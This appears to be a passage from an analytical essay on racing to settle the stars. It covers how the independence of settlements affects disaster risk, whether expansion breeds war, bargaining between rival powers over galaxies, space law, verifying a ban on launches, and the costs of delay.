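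More settlements do help against local disasters, which Ord's example also includes. If each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself, and can be resettled unless all the others fail in the same century, the total risk is lowest with about six planets, at around seven in a million. Each planet beyond that adds more risk than it removes.

The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that the laws of physics allow such a disaster, but that if they do, each system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering it in a century. The average risk per system is still one in a million, but the totals are completely different:

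| Settled systems | Chance of disaster in the first century, independent risks | The same, if physics allows it with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the risk never rises above 0.1%, however many systems people settle or however long they wait. The commenter MichaelStJules made a similar objection to Stone, comparing the situation to flipping a coin that may have heads on both sides. The longer it keeps landing heads, the more likely it is that tails is impossible. If people start with a 50% credence that a disaster is possible, and a million systems survive for five centuries, that credence falls to less than 1%, assuming Ord's rate. This reasoning is disputable for a disaster like vacuum decay, because nobody would be left to observe it. Stone replied that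 a civilisation would still have to distinguish a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time.

Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%, based on a survey of experts. Lukas Finnveden objected that the experts were estimating whether it could happen in principle, and that they thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything physics allows. This claim is too strong because, as Finnveden pointed out, physics allows a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe doesn't contain enough matter to make one. Hostile replicators are more plausible than vacuum decay, but neighbours might be able to stop them. Stone said that by "probably" in his title he meant just over 50%.

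Governance could also make the risks less independent. If every system ran the same reliable monitor, the danger would depend mostly on whether that monitor had a flaw, and a billion copies might be hardly riskier than one. But any flaw would then be present in every system. OscarD, another commenter, also worried that making systems alike would leave less room for different ways of life. Ord suggests that most settlements could have no inhabitants, or have people living in virtual worlds with no access to the machines outside. He also doubts that the risk grows with population in the same way, since a well-governed system's safety doesn't depend on its most reckless citizen.

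Fast expansion would bring some safety as well as danger, because distance would eventually protect some settlers. Once they pass the halfway distance, beyond which no signal can get home, no disaster that later starts on Earth can reach them either. Disasters starting in nearer galaxies could still reach them, but no single one could destroy everything.

### Whether expansion breeds war

Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would lead to war and great suffering. People on different worlds would develop into different species, with their own politics and religions, and no common government could keep the peace between them. Torres calls this a state of war, in the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's sense, because civilisations would live in constant fear even when they weren't fighting. With so many worlds, somebody might also run simulations in which billions of conscious beings suffered,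 and nobody could stop it.

Milan Ćirković, who co-wrote Sandberg's work on the cooling universe, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so minds that no longer reproduce biologically should lose it. Copies of a digital mind have no genes to pass on and little reason to fight over territory. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks other causes of war would be strong enough to replace evolved aggression.

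This reply is weaker than it looks, because selection doesn't need genes. Ćirković himself says elsewhere in the paper that an AI system devoted to building spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and spread its values through the universe, which is selection for expansion, much as in Hanson's model. Even peaceful groups may attack if each fears that the other will strike first.

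Ćirković's argument about distance is more convincing. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades between nearby stars. He compares the longer delays to those in ancient empires, and thinks the comparison is especially apt if people live much longer. Delays become long enough for some of Torres's consequences to follow only across the galaxy or between galaxies. He also thinks plunder would rarely be worthwhile, because defenders could use scorched-earth tactics and billions of other stars would be undefended. That makes wars for profit less likely, but not wars motivated by fear or belief.

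He rejects Torres's idea of weapons that could destroy galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. But this calculation doesn't rule out the disasters Stone describes, which would start small and spread by themselves.

Ćirković sets aside such remote dangers with the "asteroid test", under which people can accept an artificial risk if it is smaller than the largest natural risk they can't avoid. He puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century, which is the rate in Ord's example. A risk that passes the test on one planet could therefore be intolerable across a million independent systems.

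His last main objection is that people will diverge on Earth too, as they change their bodies and minds. If diversity inevitably causes war, the same argument would justify repression at home, where enemies are much easier to reach. He thinks history's worst crimes came from attempts to impose uniformity. This is a serious objection to any government strict enough to satisfy Torres. But people on Earth can negotiate within hours and watch each other's preparations, while settlers a thousand light years apart would wait two thousand years for an answer. He also argues that staying home would leave the stars to any aliens who did expand, and they might be no kinder than humans.

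### What haste adds

Banning races would not remove the dangers that come from the number of independent settlements and the distance between them. Suppose a single government settled the Milky Way at 1% of the speed of light, taking ten million years to cross it. No rival would push the government to launch doubtful probes or burn whole systems for extra speed. But once a million systems governed themselves, Ord's example would give the same 63% chance of disaster per century. The settlers would also have more time to grow apart than in a race, and messages across the galaxy would be just as slow.

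A race adds waste at the front, though probably little if probes can reach distant stars directly, and it tempts settlers to gamble at the speed ceiling. The settlers also leave as enemies, while the slow government's colonies would need time to become enemies. Settlers who leave as enemies would have less reason to save resources for later and more reason to build dangerous weapons early.

Haste is most harmful if it leaves no time to find out which disasters are possible and to design monitors against them. Probes launched without a monitor are hard to catch, and the systems they settle may remain dangerous long after the race ends.

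## Rivals agree to share the stars or to wait

Two powers that could both launch might agree on who gets which stars, or on how long everyone will wait before launching. Either deal could avoid the waste and danger of a race. How easily they could reach one depends largely on what each wants the stars for.

### A certain share or a gamble on everything

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a race in which the winner takes all ten billion galaxies. A wants room for a good society and soon runs out of uses for more. Let n galaxies give A a fraction n/(n + 1) of everything it wants, so that one galaxy gives it half and 99 galaxies give it 99%. To A, an even chance of winning every galaxy is worth no more than one guaranteed galaxy. B values every galaxy equally, so it won't give up the race for fewer than half of them.

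| Outcome | What A gets of what it wants | What B gets of what it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Race, winner takes everything | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| Five billion galaxies each | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 99 galaxies for A, the rest for B | 99% | Almost 100% |

An equal split satisfies A but doesn't benefit B. If A takes 99 galaxies and leaves the rest to B, both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a deal like this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In their example, people with fairly ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their ideal society, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, settle all the other galaxies.

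A's modest wants would weaken its bargaining position, because B could offer A just two galaxies and A would still be better off than in a race. Nash bargaining, a standard solution from game theory, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In this example, it gives A about 100,000 galaxies, or one in every 100,000.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so they could agree to share before either knows who will win. Once one of them has superintelligence, it loses that reason to share. MacAskill also thinks the favourite should accept such a deal, since a guaranteed 80% of a very large amount of resources is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of it.

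That is true only for a party whose returns diminish. A party that values every star equally is indifferent between the two, and *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to expect such parties. Very rich people would first satisfy the wants that are easily met, then spend the rest of their wealth on wants that have no such limit. The latter needn't be altruistic. Somebody might simply like collecting galaxies, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. The abundance that is supposed to make sharing attractive could therefore also produce the people who care least about a guaranteed share. This is another reason to bargain early, while a modest share would still satisfy most people.

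### When both sides want everything

If A also valued every galaxy equally, the two sides could gain from a deal only by saving what a race would destroy. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of ruining the stars for everybody, and the two sides are equally likely to win otherwise. Each side then has a 45% chance of winning and should accept any share above 45%, so a deal is possible.

Optimism could prevent a deal to share. If the chance of ruin is 10% and each side thinks it would win 60% of the races that don't end in ruin, each will demand at least 54% of the galaxies, and no division can satisfy both. With that much optimism, they can agree only if the chance of ruin is more than one in six. By contrast, A in the first example would settle for nine galaxies even if it were 90% sure of winning.

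### When the division changes how good the future is

How the two powers divided the stars would matter little if both eventually wanted the same things. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and act on it. If so, even a dictator might create an excellent future, and it wouldn't matter much who won a race.

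They think this is unlikely. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but largely because these help with almost any goal. With enough technology, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied would build very different worlds. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. In the simplest model, where two people's views drift at random from the same starting point, the expected gap between them grows with the square root of time.

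MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not an objectively correct morality exists. If one does, it would probably strike most people as alien, and they might not act on it even if they knew what it was. If none exists, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral views. Both arguments assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. Someone who thinks that many different societies would be nearly as good as possible has much less reason to care which of two human powers gets a galaxy.

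Suppose an impartial observer values A's use of a galaxy at 1 and B's at 0.1. If A and B split the galaxies equally, the average value per galaxy is 0.55. If they race at even odds and the winner takes everything, the expected average is also 0.55. For an observer who gives every galaxy equal weight, sharing doesn't improve the future on average unless it avoids damage from the race or lets the two sides trade.

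Trade could help a great deal if one use of a galaxy can satisfy both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. The groups could create beings that are both blissful and wise. If a galaxy of these beings gave each group 90% of what it could get from a galaxy of its own, both groups would do much better than if they split the galaxies evenly and ignored each other's wishes.

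Similar values can make trade harder. If two religious groups want to fill the universe with worship of different gods, no use of a galaxy would satisfy both, though either group might easily make a deal with environmentalists. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who want AI successors to take it somewhere radically different. Both want to avoid catastrophe, and the contributor thinks they might be able to compromise on what should come next. Compromise would be easy if the first group wanted only a galaxy or two for humans, but nearly impossible if it wanted no inhuman civilisation anywhere.

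If the best moral view values every galaxy equally, it may gain little from trading with other views that do the same, so its initial share matters a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population. By that estimate, if one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, these altruists would make up only about 1% of the people competing for most of the galaxies.

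A share can also give its owner a way to threaten others. If B cares about animals and A doesn't, A could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless B gives up some of its galaxies. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out the worst threats. This would lower the value of the future by two percentage points if good and bad counted equally, but it would make the whole future worse than nothing if bad things counted 100 times as much as good ones.

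When one side would do great harm with its share, dividing the stars could be worse than racing for them. Suppose B would fill some of its galaxies with torture, and this would spoil the future however well A did elsewhere. A race at even odds leaves a 50% chance of avoiding the torture, but a division without further conditions makes the torture certain. A deal would be worth making only if it limited what each side could do with its galaxies, and those limits would have to hold across distances too great for either side to check easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

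They put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. MacAskill had earlier put it below 1%, and the prospect of convergence and trade was a large part of why he raised his estimate. These numbers are judgements, but the change shows how much he thinks a good bargain could be worth.

### What the law says now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. On its face, this rules out national ownership of other stars. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But any country can leave with one year's notice, and a one-year lead would be enough to win some of the races described earlier.

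The treaty says less about private use. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own, use and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, but claims no US sovereignty over those bodies. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for space exploration that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, say that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation.

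The distinction between owning ore and owning the ground makes sense for a small mine on the Moon but not for self-replicating industry. A company that takes apart every planet around a star and captures all its light has taken the star system, even if it never claims any territory. Forethought calls the US position very permissive and says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, so they saw an unusual chance to influence the rules.

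### Rules for leaving the solar system

MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree that missions beyond the solar system need a high degree of international consensus. A clause in a new treaty could require international agreement for travel to other stars or for claims to what is there. MacAskill also suggests allowing such travel only after checks that its purpose is scientific. He thinks negotiators might accept a clause like this with little resistance because hardly anyone has plans it would block.

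MacAskill and Moorhouse list several options for the solar system, including a ban on taking certain resources and a requirement for UN approval. The rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill also wants major new laws to expire unless people renew them, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones five years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

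A temporary ban on interstellar launches could be dangerous if everybody knows when it ends. In the ban's last year, each side would have reason to prepare a fleet, and the side that expected to be slower would have reason to launch before it ended. A ban that lasted until the parties agreed on a replacement would avoid that deadline, but it would let whichever side preferred the ban block any change.

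Countries may find it easier to agree on these proposals now, while nobody can send a self-replicating probe anywhere. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that countries might agree most readily on questions that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the last major space agreement has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a clause adopted now could still be in force when somebody is able to launch. But MacAskill says governments don't seriously discuss rules for rapid expansion into space, presumably because they see almost no chance of it within 10 to 30 years. At the time of writing, *Space governance* counted fewer than five people researching the subject with the long-term future in mind.

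A harder objection is that a power strong enough to take the stars could ignore a treaty. The best reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that a law plainly forbidding an exclusive grab for resources could make other countries more likely to intervene while they are still strong enough to stop it. This could work if several powers stay similar in strength, but it wouldn't restrain a country that had already outgrown everyone else.

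Superintelligent advisers might also make today's rules obsolete. On this view, people should make sure that AI systems have good goals and then let them write better rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a temporary ban on launches would give people time to get advice from these systems, whereas a launch could make the advice useless. Their argument best supports simple rules that keep choices open, and gives little support to dividing up particular galaxies now, when no one knows who the parties will be or what they will want.

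### Catching a hidden launch

One secret launch could break an agreement to wait. Each side's temptation to cheat depends on how much it values extra stars. Suppose A and B both value every galaxy equally and have agreed to take half each. If B launches secretly and succeeds, it gets everything. If A finds out in time, they race, and each expects 45%, as before. B then does better by cheating if its chance of success is more than 9%. A party that was content with 99 galaxies would need to be more than 98% sure of success.

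Once industry in space had grown large, inspectors couldn't rely on measurements of energy use to detect a secret launch. A power with 1% of a Dyson swarm could collect enough energy to launch one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes, carrying a 30-gram replicator, in about 1.4 milliseconds. Inspectors would notice that energy missing from a year's accounts only if the accounts were accurate to about one part in 22 billion. They would do better to look for the launcher, which might be enormous, and to control who can build replicators.

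Before anyone has a large swarm of collectors around the Sun, a launch is much harder to hide, because it takes years' worth of humanity's present energy use. The powers could therefore verify a ban on launches more easily if they also limited the number of collectors. MacAskill thinks countries could monitor limits on physical industry more easily than limits on AI software, because factories and power stations are visible and take longer to build. But limiting collectors would mean giving up a great deal of growth.

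AI systems might be able to enforce an agreement that people couldn't. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes treaties that two countries design all their military and police AI systems to obey. Each country would have to verify the other's systems, which would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. A shared AI inspector could also examine secret sites, report only whether it had found a forbidden launcher, and then forget everything else. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had given the inspector a hidden loyalty.

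Inspectors might not have to find a launch immediately. If a settler needs 20 years to secure a star, as Stone guesses, a rival with equally fast probes and a fleet ready to leave at once could discover the launch 15 years late and still arrive in time to contest the star. If a settler can secure a star within a year, 15 years would be far too late. The rival could also use its ready fleet to cheat, and inspectors can't tell from the hardware whether it intends to.

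### What waiting costs everyone

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argues that people should put safety before speed in settling space, even though starlight escapes unused in the meantime. He calculates that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies would lose a hundred trillion potential lives, even if all future people were biological. But for a utilitarian, he argues, reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

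Ord reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how many galaxies would drift out of reach during a delay. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies now reachable, waiting 50 million years about 1%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. These shares are almost the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Stars also burn fuel in the meantime, but a Sun-like star uses only about one part in ten billion of its lifetime supply each year, so this doesn't change the conclusion much.

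Ord says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy, by just one part in five billion. In *The Precipice*, he rejects "a grand strategy of haste" for this reason. Because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, probes that kept up their speed could make up for a year's wait by travelling about two centimetres a second faster. If the expansion of the universe is not accelerating, we would lose even less by waiting.

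If a complete Dyson swarm can power launches to hundreds of millions of galaxies in hours, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, people could spend 10,000 years deciding what to do and still launch within a day of deciding. The delay would put about one in 500,000 reachable galaxies out of range, and sending the probes 200 metres a second faster would make up for it.

Staying in one solar system may risk losing far more to catastrophe than to cosmic expansion. If the risk of a catastrophe that ended all hope of settlement were 0.1% a year, waiting a century would carry a risk of nearly 10%. The expected loss would be almost five million times the loss from cosmic expansion over the same century. Settling a few nearby stars as a backup could remove much of the risk, but somebody could use any of those settlements as a base for reaching all the other stars. Rivals would have to agree on who ran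 the backups before anyone built them.

### Other civilisations

Rivals would lose more by waiting if aliens were also expanding. Sandberg considers civilisations that appear at random with an average density λ. His approach is similar to a model by S. Jay Olson (2015), in which civilisations expand aggressively and turn the matter they control into waste heat. The typical distance between neighbours is roughly λ^(−1/3), so with one civilisation in every cube a billion light years across, neighbours are typically about a billion light years apart.

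Sandberg suggests concentrating on targets about that far away. Closer regions are probably free of aliens but contain few stars, and aliens will probably have claimed more distant ones before humans arrive. If nobody knows the density of alien civilisations even to within a factor of a million, he finds that each doubling of distance should get about equal priority. Aliens don't affect when to launch if they are so rare that humans wouldn't meet any within reach. His printed formula puts this limit at about 17 civilisations in the reachable universe, but he seems to have inverted a fraction, and the correct figure is roughly one.

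In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) estimate how common expanding alien civilisations are. They argue that humans have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe because these civilisations will eventually fill space and prevent new ones from evolving, so any species like ours has to appear before then. By their estimate, expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and humans could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. The estimate depends on how many unlikely steps evolution needed to produce intelligent life, and Earth is the only planet where anyone can observe the result.

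Even in their model, humanity would lose little territory by delaying briefly. If two civilisations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light and one starts a year late, they meet half a light year closer to the late starter's home. If humans met aliens in every direction after 200 million years, they would lose about one part in 130 million of their eventual territory for each year they waited. That is nearly 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but they would still lose less than one part in a million by waiting a century.

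Aliens would reduce the number of galaxies humans could settle much more than they would increase the loss from delay. Hanson and colleagues expect each expanding civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse count ten billion within reach. Whether the difference is a loss depends on what the aliens do with their share. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. If they would use it as well as humans would, a late human launch wastes little, although humans get less.

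### How a cheap delay can ruin one rival

By Ord's figures, if A and B both wait for a century, they together lose about 300 of 20 billion galaxies. If B promises to wait but launches anyway, and A finds out a year later, A could lose all ten billion galaxies in its half, assuming both sides' probes travel at the same top speed and a year is enough to secure a star. A's loss from waiting therefore depends on whether B waits too, which Ord's calculation for humanity as a whole does not address.

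A delay can shift power between the two sides even if both keep to the agreement. Suppose A and B begin with equal industries, but A's doubles every 12 months and B's every 13. After ten years, A's industry is 1.7 times as large as B's, and after 50 years it is 14 times as large. B should therefore refuse a 50-year ban on launches unless the two sides first fix their shares and give each other the means to enforce them. A side with a temporary lead in probe technology would lose its advantage by waiting, so it might demand a larger share as compensation.

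The powers could avoid part of this problem by launching together and deciding later. MacAskill imagines probes that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A joint fleet could secure the stars and leave them mostly unused until a message arrived with the decision. If the fleet travelled at 99% of the speed of light and the message left a century later, the message would overtake the probes after about 9,900 light years and reach every target beyond that distance first, including every other large galaxy.

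Such a fleet would protect both sides only if neither could command it alone. The probes might require coded approval from both powers, but one power could conquer the other during the century of discussion and take its codes. The probes would also need AI systems that kept to the agreement without supervision for millions or billions of years.
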